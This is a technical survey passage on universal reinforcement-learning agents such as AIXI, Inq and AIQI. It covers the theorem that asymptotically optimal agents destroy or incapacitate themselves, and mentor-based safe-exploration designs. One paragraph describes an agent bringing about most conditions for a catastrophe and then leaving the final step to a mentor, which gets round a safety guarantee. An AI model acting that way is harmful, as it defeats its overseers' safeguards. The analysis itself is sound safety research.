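The proof shows that Inq runs out of things to learn. Let $p_t$ be the probability of following a new $m$-step expedition at step $t$. Inq completes the expedition with probability $p_t^m$, and its expected information gain is at least $p_t/\eta$. Since the total information is limited by the entropy of the prior, the sum of all these gains is finite:

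$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_t^{\,m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta \cdot \text{entropy of the prior}}{w(\mu)}.$$

So $p_t$ goes to zero with probability 1. This can happen only if Inq expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative $m$-step plan, and then the mixture predicts the results of *every* $m$-step plan almost perfectly. With a bounded horizon, some fixed $m$ covers nearly all the discount weight, so AIXI's action is close to optimal. Inq almost always takes that action, because its total probability of exploring goes to zero.

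Randomness is therefore needed only so that every expedition keeps some chance of being completed as long as it is informative. The inequality also indicates how long this may take. With an entropy of 10, $\eta = 1$ and a weight of $2^{-20}$ for the true environment, it allows $p_t$ for ten-step expeditions to stay above 1/2,000 for about $10^{44}$ steps.

If the horizon grows, more distant events may start to matter to the agent faster than it can learn about them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

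### Learning without planning

All the agents so far plan by searching through possible futures in a model of the environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a Bayes mixture over environments and a second mixture over policies, which learns from the agent's own actions to predict what the agent will do next. For each possible action, Self-AIXI estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action now and then behaves as predicted. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Each choice slightly improves on the predicted behaviour, and the mixture over policies then learns to predict the improved behaviour.

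Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture converges in mean to AIXI's. AIXI may never become optimal, so this means only that Self-AIXI approaches the best value by its own beliefs. The theorem assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times its shortfall after its own action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first can be only about 1% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that this condition holds except in exotic classes.

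Kim and Lee avoid this assumption in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. They also introduce AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), the first agent proven to come close to optimal in general reinforcement learning without using a model of the environment.

AIQI directly predicts its return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, for each available action. It learns from past returns, which it inserts into its history. An action's return is known only $H$ steps later, so the agent inserts returns at intervals of $N \ge H$ steps and uses $N$ separate predictors, one for each position in the cycle. Each predictor is a Bayes mixture and uses returns rounded down to one of $M$ levels. With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

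AIQI is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays below any number greater than $\varepsilon$. The designer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired but must fix it in advance. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires an exploration rate $\tau$ of at most 1 in 10,000, at least 10,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 917 steps and a period $N$ of at least 1,307 steps. It also requires a grain of truth, here meaning that the class of predictors must contain the true distribution of returns, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour.

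The proof starts from on-policy convergence. Every action always has a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so any plan of fixed length has some fixed chance of occurring. Accurate predictions about the agent's own behaviour therefore become accurate predictions for every such plan. AIQI's action is then nearly the best one, *assuming that AIQI itself chooses all later actions*. Now let $\delta_\infty$ be the agent's full gap in value and $\delta_1$ the gap that comes from the present action alone. Kim and Lee show that

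$$\delta_\infty(\text{now}) \;\le\; \gamma \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(\text{next step})\big] + \delta_1(\text{now}),$$

where the expectation is for one particular choice of action. Applying this inequality $L$ times leaves a sum of small one-step gaps and a remainder of at most $\gamma^L$, which is negligible when $L$ is large.

This argument depends on the fixed exploration rate, which also keeps AIQI from becoming fully optimal. In a bandit where one lever gives 1 and the other 0, an agent with $\tau = 0.0001$ loses 50 units of reward per million steps forever. Its regret is linear even here, where Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. The rate has to be so low because in some environments one wrong action forfeits the reward of many later steps. But a low rate also makes long plans extremely improbable. With two actions and the figures above, the agent's predictions must be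 accurate to about one part in $10^{1{,}682}$ for the proof to hold. If $\tau$ decreased toward zero, the required accuracy would keep increasing, and the proof does not show that the predictions would become accurate enough.

AIQI is also not self-optimising in the sense of the discounted theorem for AIXI, which requires an agent to act well when it takes over on a history that another policy produced. Kim and Lee's counterexample consists of repeated short episodes. In a version with two-step episodes, taking action 1 twice gives reward 1 at the end, taking action 1 and then something else gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. The earlier policy followed a first action 1 with a second one only 15% of the time, so starting with action 1 brought 0.15 on average. AIQI correctly predicts the rewards under that policy's behaviour and therefore concludes that another start is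 better. AIXI would plan to take action 1 twice and get the full reward.

When AIQI acts on its own history, its value in the mixture eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value. Kim and Lee prove this for every policy that is strongly $\varepsilon$-optimal throughout the class. For such agents, the conflict between exploring enough and being Bayes-optimal therefore fades with time.

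### Experiments

In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared several universal agents in gridworlds, small mazes that an agent explores cell by cell. They used AIXIjs, a general reinforcement learning demo that Aslanides had written. The agents in such tests are approximations with small environment classes and short planning horizons.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Inq with the same software and conventions. A dispenser in one cell of the grid gave reward 1 with probability 0.75. They averaged the results over 50 simulations, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a planning horizon of six steps. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling did about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again did about equally well, but Thompson sampling did worse. The likely reason is that the Thompson agent often drew an environment whose dispenser was more than six steps away and then moved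 at random, whereas Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit new cells. This disadvantage comes from the short planning horizon, which the theorem about Thompson sampling doesn't assume.

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in five small tasks. Their baseline was an earlier approximation of AIXI that learns a model from recent history and plans by simulating many possible futures with random actions. Their own version chose the simulated actions using a learned model of the agent's behaviour. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

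| Task | AIXI approximation | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped in the last three tasks, though each score comes from a single run. Both versions still plan, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve planning, but not that it can replace planning.

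Kim and Lee tested AIQI without planning. They compared a computable version of it with the same AIXI approximation in Kuhn poker, biased rock-paper-scissors and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs for each. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for only 10,000, because planning made each of its steps much slower. In the grid, they also reduced the approximation's simulations per step to 40. AIQI did better in all three tasks for the same computing time, though Kim and Lee plot the results as curves and give no final scores. They say the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment is therefore evidence that AIQI is efficient, but it hardly tests the optimality theorem, because AIQI used a period of $N = H$, which is shorter than the theorem requires.

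### Limits without rates

The table lists what researchers have proved about each agent. All the results assume that the true environment is in the agent's class.

| Agent | Class of environments | Guarantee | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst policy | Deterministic computable | Weak asymptotic optimality | Geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Countable, stochastic | Weak asymptotic optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
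| Optimistic agent | Finite, deterministic | Exactly optimal from some step on, with a bound on bad steps | Geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | Countable, stochastic | Asymptotic optimality in mean | None |
| Inq | Countable, stochastic | Strong asymptotic optimality | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy |
| Self-AIXI | Countable, stochastic | Value in the mixture converges in mean to AIXI's | Grain of truth, "sensible off-policy" |
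| Self-AIXI with random actions | Countable, stochastic | Strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality | Grain of truth, geometric discounting |
| AIQI | Any class for which the grain of truth holds | Strong asymptotic $\varepsilon$-optimality | Grain of truth, discounting at least as steep as geometric |

Of these guarantees, only the optimistic agent's bound specifies how long the agent takes to get close to optimal. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. The prize example supports this for rates that must hold in all environments at once. For every step $t$, there is an environment in which the prize has only just become available. An agent that rarely explores at that step is far from optimal in that environment, while one that explores heavily is far from optimal in an environment with no prize. A rate could still depend on the true environment,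 but the agent doesn't know which environment that is. The optimistic agent's bound avoids this problem only because its class of environments is finite, and the bound grows without limit as the class grows.

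## What does an agent risk by exploring enough?

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep testing actions whose results it doesn't know, and in an environment with traps some of those tests are fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that, with probability 1, such an agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so.

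### A small risk, repeated forever

Suppose that one untested action is in fact fatal, and that at each step $t$ from 2 on the agent tries it with probability $1/t$, independently of the other steps. The probability that the agent is still alive after step $T$ is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdots \tfrac{T-1}{T} = \frac1T.$$

After a million steps, one such agent in a million is left, and the probability of surviving forever is zero.

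If the agent tries the action with probability $1/t^2$ instead, its chance of surviving is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t^2}\Big) = \frac{T+1}{2T} \;\to\; \frac12.$$

Half of these agents live forever, but only because they never try the action. Suppose instead that the action is harmless and brings a large prize if taken at step 1,000 or later. The first agent finds the prize with probability 1, while the second almost always misses it, because the chance that it ever tries the action that late is one in a thousand.

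Every other schedule of independent trials faces the same dilemma. If the trial probabilities have a finite sum, the agent may survive, but it tries the action only finitely many times and may stop too early. If the sum is infinite, the agent makes as many trials as it needs, but it dies if the action is fatal.

Death may still take a very long time. If each trial has a 1% chance of killing the agent, 87% of agents that use the $1/t$ schedule are alive after a million steps, and about half are still alive at step $10^{30}$.

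### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem covers any event that one could recognise from the agent's complete history. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if there are

- a situation that a program can recognise from the history and that keeps recurring forever,
- a computable plan for what to do in that situation,
- a fixed number of steps $k$ and a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$, such that following the plan for $k$ steps causes the event with a probability of more than $\varepsilon$.

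A robot that regularly works on a roof has this kind of access to its own destruction, because it could walk over the edge on any visit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that an event "becomes inaccessible" if it is not accessible infinitely often. They call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible.

They deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Neither definition is quite right for an agent that has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine, but the theorem holds for every definition.

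Being "incapacitated", in the sense of being unable to destroy oneself, is sometimes less serious than the word suggests. A chess program cannot destroy itself by playing chess, and nobody would call it incapacitated for that reason. But a person or an autopilot that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose most other abilities. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that even a pen gives a person the means to self-destruct, as staff at mental hospitals know.

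The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible value. Rewards of 1 may occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. The conclusion is that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in such an environment, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

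A robot that can either fall off the roof or build a permanent fence around it will therefore eventually do one or the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The same argument applies to harms other than the robot's own destruction, such as setting fire to the building.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if it is accessible from a situation that takes up a positive share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal agent can avoid a hazard it meets only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because any mistakes it makes at those steps take up a vanishing share of its time.

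### Why the agent tries everything

The main step in the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". It states that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out every computable plan, for any number of steps, infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that the agent completes some plan only $n-1$ times in its whole life, although the situation where the plan starts keeps recurring.
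2. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until the agent completes the plan for the $n$th time, and gives reward 1 forever after that. This environment is computable, so the agent must become optimal in it too.
3. The agent never completes the plan again, so it has the same experiences in $\nu$ as in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
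4. If the plan is a single action, the agent is one action away from heaven in $\nu$ every time the situation recurs. The optimal value is then 1, and the gap between it and the agent's value does not shrink to zero. This contradicts strong optimality.
5. Longer plans follow one action at a time. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ actions infinitely often, it is infinitely often one action away from heaven in some $\nu$, so it must also take the last action infinitely often.

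The proof has to build up long plans in this way because a distant heaven may not matter to the agent. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a heaven that begins in a thousand steps carries only 0.004% of the discount weight. The agent could therefore ignore it at the start of the plan, but could no longer do so right before the last action.

The theorem follows from the lemma. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some plan causes it with probability more than $\varepsilon$ each time, and the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. The probability of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is below 1% after 459 attempts.

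Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything in this sense, even without the No Heaven assumption. This matters for Thompson sampling because Leike and colleagues proved it optimal only in mean, and neither theorem covers that form of optimality. If a single action is fatal, an environment in which that action leads to heaven still agrees with everything a Thompson sampling agent has seen, so it keeps its posterior weight until the agent tries the action. The agent eventually samples that environment and takes the fatal action.

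They also tested approximations of these three agents in a 10 × 10 gridworld with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Each agent's prior gave every cell a one-in-four chance of containing a trap. By that prior, entering an untested cell was worth at most

$$0.25 \cdot (-30) + 0.75 \cdot 1 = -6.75,$$

yet all three agents explored until they fell into traps. The test averaged only 20 runs, but other random seeds gave similar results.

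### Optimal inside a trap

A destroyed agent still satisfies asymptotic optimality, because no other policy could do better from where it is. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that an agent would count as optimal even if it steered into a "hell" state it could not escape. They thought this problem was unavoidable when learning in non-ergodic environments. It also affects PAC ("probably approximately correct") algorithms for MDPs, which limit how often an agent acts clearly worse than the best policy from its present state.

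The criterion can therefore rank an agent that earns less reward above one that earns more. Take an environment with three levers. The first always gives 0.9, the second always gives 0.95, and the third kills the agent, which then gets 0 forever. An agent that always pulls the first lever has a gap of 0.05 at every step, so it fails the strong, mean and weak versions of asymptotic optimality. An agent that pulls the third lever has no gap from then on, so it meets all three versions in this environment.

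Leike and Hutter raised the same objection in 2015 and described traps as places where the optimal policy is simple but the rewards may be very low. They added that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it believes great losses or serious danger are very likely. A year later, Leike and colleagues warned readers to take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt". Under this criterion, an agent has no incentive to avoid traps and even has to explore them all, since any might contain treasure.

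Together with the theorem, this is a serious objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal. The agent has to take fatal risks to meet the criterion, and once it has died, the criterion no longer distinguishes it from an agent that chose well. Sublinear regret does not have this defect, but no agent can guarantee it in environments with traps.

### Caution depends on the prior

A Bayes-optimal agent can refuse to try a dangerous action. Suppose a safe action always gives reward 0.5, while an untested action leads either to reward 1 forever or to death, which is worth 0. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to the good outcome, trying the untested action is worth $p$, so the agent tries it only if $p$ is above 0.5. At $p = 0.4$ it never does, and if the action would have led to the good outcome, the agent loses 0.5 per step for the rest of its life. An agent that must become optimal in every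 computable environment has to try the action even if $p$ is one in a million.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter illustrate this with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. He was right not to jump, but never trying meant that he was not asymptotically optimal.

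His caution was reasonable because his beliefs about falling were reasonable. A Bayesian agent with a dogmatic prior is just as cautious about harmless actions, and one with an overconfident prior may jump. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. A designer therefore has to choose between two risks. An agent that relies on its prior is only as careful as the prior makes it, while an agent whose eventual success doesn't depend on its prior has to try actions that may kill it.

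In the comments under Cohen's post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Dai asked why one should not simply prefer Bayes-optimality to asymptotic optimality. Cohen agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but noted that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so Bayes-optimality alone doesn't ensure that the balance is right.

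Bayes-optimality is also hard to compute when there are traps. The post *computational complexity of rl with traps* considers an agent with an explicit list of candidate MDPs. If there are no traps, a form of Thompson sampling runs in polynomial time and comes close to Bayes-optimal in the long run. It loses this near-optimality when there are traps, because it will almost certainly enter any trap given enough time. An update to the post reports that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy to a fine enough accuracy is NP-hard when there are traps, even if the environments are deterministic.

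An agent can also be cautious without assigning danger a precise probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a "trap bandit", where the world is either safe or risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over the levers' payoffs, but it leaves the probability of a risky world open and prepares for the worse case. This makes it less dependent on its prior, but when only 1% of worlds are risky, its caution in the safe ones gives it substantially higher regret than the ordinary Bayesian agents.

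### Recoverable worlds and warning signs

The theorem is not a concern if no mistake is permanent. In a recoverable environment, an agent can try everything and still get back to nearly the value it would have had. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to childhood, when parents try to make the surroundings safe enough that a child who explores may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

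The result also weakens if an agent can infer hazards from safe evidence. Suppose every door has a sign describing what is behind it. An agent has opened a thousand doors marked "cold" or "noisy" and found every sign true, so it has good reason to leave the door marked "fatal" shut. If its class contains only environments with truthful signs, it can leave that door shut and still be asymptotically optimal. But the class of all computable environments also contains one where only the "fatal" sign is false and the door leads to heaven. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal there too has to open the door. Excluding that environment is a sensible assumption, but the agent cannot test it safely.

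A commenter on Cohen's post similarly objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow and so don't need such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Rohin Shah argued in the same discussion that some exploration is safe once an agent has a good model. For example, someone can try an unfamiliar food without knowing whether it will taste good, while being confident that it isn't poisonous. This describes most everyday exploration well, but such exploration is safe only to the extent that the model is right about what is poisonous.

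*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits, for a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot safely learn when committing would earn a positive reward, and sublinear regret is impossible. The paper's positive results cover inputs drawn from any fixed distribution, with bounds that depend on how often the agent meets very unfamiliar inputs.

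Researchers still disagree about what to do with agents like AIXI that explore too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, which helps with a bad prior but exposes the agent to every trap it can reach. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the right behaviour in the presence of traps "a big open question" for both theories. Cohen advises in the post, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and recommends letting a trusted person or system explore instead. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise hold that an agent in fully general environments cannot guarantee its safety alone and needs outside guidance.

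## Can a mentor's advice restore a bound on lost reward?

Suppose the agent in Heaven and Hell can let a mentor take its first action, where the mentor is a person or trusted program that already knows which action leads to heaven. The agent then gets reward 1 forever, and its regret is 0 in both environments. An agent learning alone cannot achieve this in both, because it finds out which action leads to heaven only after it has chosen.

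An agent can match any mentor by letting the mentor choose every action, but this takes up all of the mentor's time, and the agent never does better than the mentor. The interesting theorems therefore limit how often the agent queries the mentor as well as how much reward it loses. Either the number of queries must grow more slowly than time, or the probability of a query must go to zero.

The theorems also differ in whether they compare the agent with the best policy or only with the mentor, and in whether the comparison starts at the first step or at the agent's present situation. If it starts at the present situation, an agent already in hell meets the standard, as it does under asymptotic optimality.

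### Mentee

After proving that asymptotically optimal agents destroy or incapacitate themselves, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes AIXI's action or lets the mentor choose. It has a Bayes mixture over all computable environments and another over a countable class of policies that the mentor might be following. It defers to the mentor with probability

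$$\sum_{m \ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant and $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by following the mentor for $m$ steps. Terms that refer to times before the first step drop out. The rule closely resembles that of Inq, the strongly asymptotically optimal agent, except that the mentor now carries out the expeditions.

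The theorem requires a bounded horizon, priors with finite entropy, and a mentor whose policy is in the class, but the mentor need not be close to optimal. With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and so does any shortfall in Mentee's value relative to the mentor's. The proof again relies on the fact that the agent can gain only finite information. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee correctly predicts the reward from both the mentor's policy and its own, so it would detect any shortfall.

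The theorem gives no rate, and the proof suggests that learning can take a very long time. With a prior entropy of 10, $\eta = 1$ and a weight of $2^{-20}$ for the true environment and mentor together, the proof allows the $m=1$ term alone to exceed 0.1 on an average of about 520 million steps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in the gridworld whose traps had caught Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and the three other agents, and deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The result shows that an agent can learn about dangers from a mentor and then use this knowledge better than the mentor does, although a mentor that moves at random is easy to outperform.

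However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that it may still destroy itself on a step where it acts for itself. Heaven and Hell shows how serious this is. On the first step, only the terms with $k=0$ remain, so the probability of deferring is at most

$$\sum_{m \ge 1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1 \approx 0.645,$$

however much the mentor could teach. Otherwise Mentee takes the action that its prior favours. In one of the two environments it therefore goes to hell with probability at least 0.355, even with a perfect mentor beside it. The theorem still holds there, because it compares Mentee with the mentor on Mentee's own history.

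Mentee also infers too little from the mentor's actions, because its beliefs about the mentor and about the environment are independent. If the mentor walks past a door a thousand times, Mentee learns that the mentor avoids the door but nothing about what is behind it. If its prior gives a 60% chance of heaven behind the door and a 40% chance of death, and staying outside is worth 0.5, Mentee will still open the door whenever it acts for itself.

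### Planning for the worst

An agent more pessimistic than AIXI about the unknown would ask before opening the door. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* by reversing Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent.

1. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 0.95.
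2. It rates each policy by its lowest value in any of these environments, and picks the policy with the highest rating.
3. It draws an environment and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and works out the value of that policy in that environment. If this exceeds the rating of its own policy by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor act.
4. It always lets the mentor act if its own policy has a rating of 0.

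In Heaven and Hell with equal weights, a threshold of 0.95 keeps both environments. Every first action then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent is certain to ask the mentor.

Under geometric discounting, the pessimistic agent has the same guarantees as Mentee. Along its own history, its value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and its probability of querying the mentor goes to zero. These guarantees again include no convergence rates. They require the true rewards to stay above some positive number, which prevents the agent from querying forever under the last rule.

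Cohen and Hutter also prove a guarantee about safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's class must contain all environments that a program can simulate within related limits. Then the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant $c_E$ compares this with the weight of an environment $\mu_E$, which behaves like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever. Their predictions match until $E$ happens, so the ratio of their weights stays constant until then. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep $\mu_E$ among the plausible environments, any action that would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either finds a better action or asks the mentor.

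This is the same mechanism as in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where a threat of hell kept AIXI from ever testing an alternative. Here the caution protects the agent, and the mentor can remove it where it is groundless. If the mentor causes $E$ and the rewards continue, that refutes $\mu_E$. The theorem is attractive because the designers don't need to describe $E$ or even foresee it.

The agent can need to be extremely pessimistic. With $w(\mu) = 2^{-20}$ and $c_E = 2^{-10}$, it must leave out less than about a hundred-billionth of the total weight to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. If this raises the weight of the true environment to 1/2, the agent may leave out about five millionths.

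The guarantee also covers only the final step towards an event, as one of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives reward 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The pessimistic agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time, so it does better than the mentor. Let $E$ be the event that an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, $E$ would probably never happen. With the pessimistic agent, $E$ happens with probability 1 for any $\beta$. The safety theorem still applies, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the mentor almost certainly makes the choice that completes $E$. Similarly, an agent could bring about most of the conditions for a catastrophe and then hand over to a mentor whose ordinary behaviour completes it.

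### A regret bound in the presence of traps

Neither agent has a bound on reward lost since the first step. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved such a bound for a narrower class of environments, measuring regret against the best policy.

The agent starts with $N$ equally probable hypotheses, each describing a finite-state MDP and the mentor's policy in it. In every hypothesis, the mentor must be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that in every state it takes only actions that preserve the best achievable long-run value, and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. The agent uses Thompson sampling with an added safety check.

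1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis according to the current weights.
2. At each step, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis. If the mentor might take this action in the present state under *every* remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the weights on the new state and on the mentor's action, if there was one. It discards any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

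Unlike Mentee, this agent can learn about traps from the mentor's choices, because a sane mentor takes only actions that are safe in the current state. In Heaven and Hell, each action is one that a sane mentor would never take under one of the two hypotheses, so the agent delegates and immediately learns from the mentor's choice which environment it is in.

With suitable settings, the total discounted regret is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$, out of a total possible reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The number of delegations is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$ with probability close to 1. Ignoring all other factors, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9999$ loses about 10% of the possible reward and delegates about 10 times. At $\gamma = 1 - 10^{-8}$, it loses about 1% and delegates about 100 times.

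Delegations are rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ on what the mentor might do, so seeing the mentor's action reduces its uncertainty. The expected reduction per delegation is at least on the order of $\eta\epsilon$, and the initial uncertainty is at most $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

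The agent can also greatly outperform its mentor. Consider a bandit with ten levers, where one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. No lever is a trap, so a mentor who pulls levers at random is sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would average 0.1 per step, while Kosoy's agent approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

However, the other factors in the bound are large. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and a value of 10 for the quantity that measures how much harm a non-fatal mistake can do, the bound on the fraction of reward lost is about $137\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, leaving out one unspecified constant. It falls below 0.1 only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 3.5 trillion steps. The designer must also fix $\gamma$ in advance.

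Some risk of a fatal mistake remains because the agent discards improbable hypotheses. If it kept them, it might have to delegate to the mentor over every remote possibility. With probability at most $\eta(N-1)$, the agent discards the true hypothesis, and it may then enter a trap that it no longer considers possible. With $N = 10$ hypotheses and $\eta = 0.001$, this probability is at most 0.9%.

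### When no state ever comes back

An agent can eventually ask the mentor about every state if there are finitely many. A surgeon or a driver never meets exactly the same situation twice, so an agent in their place has to judge whether advice from one situation applies to another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this problem first for safety alone, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

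At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input, a point in $n$-dimensional space, and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities and can learn about them only by asking and by assuming "local generalization", which means that if it copies what the mentor did at another input, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step falls by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

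Even so, an agent cannot be safe in general if its number of queries grows more slowly than $T$. Its worst-case regret then approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing it gives the agent no information about the other sections. The number of sections must grow faster than the number of queries, so that the agent has to guess in most of them, but more slowly than $T$, because the wrong action becomes less dangerous as the sections shrink.

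For example, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and $L = 1$, at least 9,000 sections never get a query. A wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and a guess is wrong half the time. Over the roughly 900,000 steps in those sections, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 11, so the agent's chance of avoiding them all is about 1 in 77,000.

This mentor follows 10,000 unrelated rules. The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is enough for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees the right answer after each guess. A finite VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, is also enough if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.

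The algorithm assigns weights to candidate policies and queries the mentor at random steps to update them. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every input where the mentor has demonstrated the action the algorithm is about to take. The updates keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. For $T$ inputs in $n$ dimensions, regret is at most $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ with $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ queries, up to constants and logarithms. Ignoring those factors, a million inputs in one dimension would give an extra risk of about 1% and require about 100,000 queries.

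Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions while needing ever less help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, showed that it can. They let the mentor and the agent each start from the same state and compare their total rewards, so an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven has a regret of $T-1$. Regret and the number of queries are both at most on the order of

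$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to constants and logarithms, even with infinitely many states.

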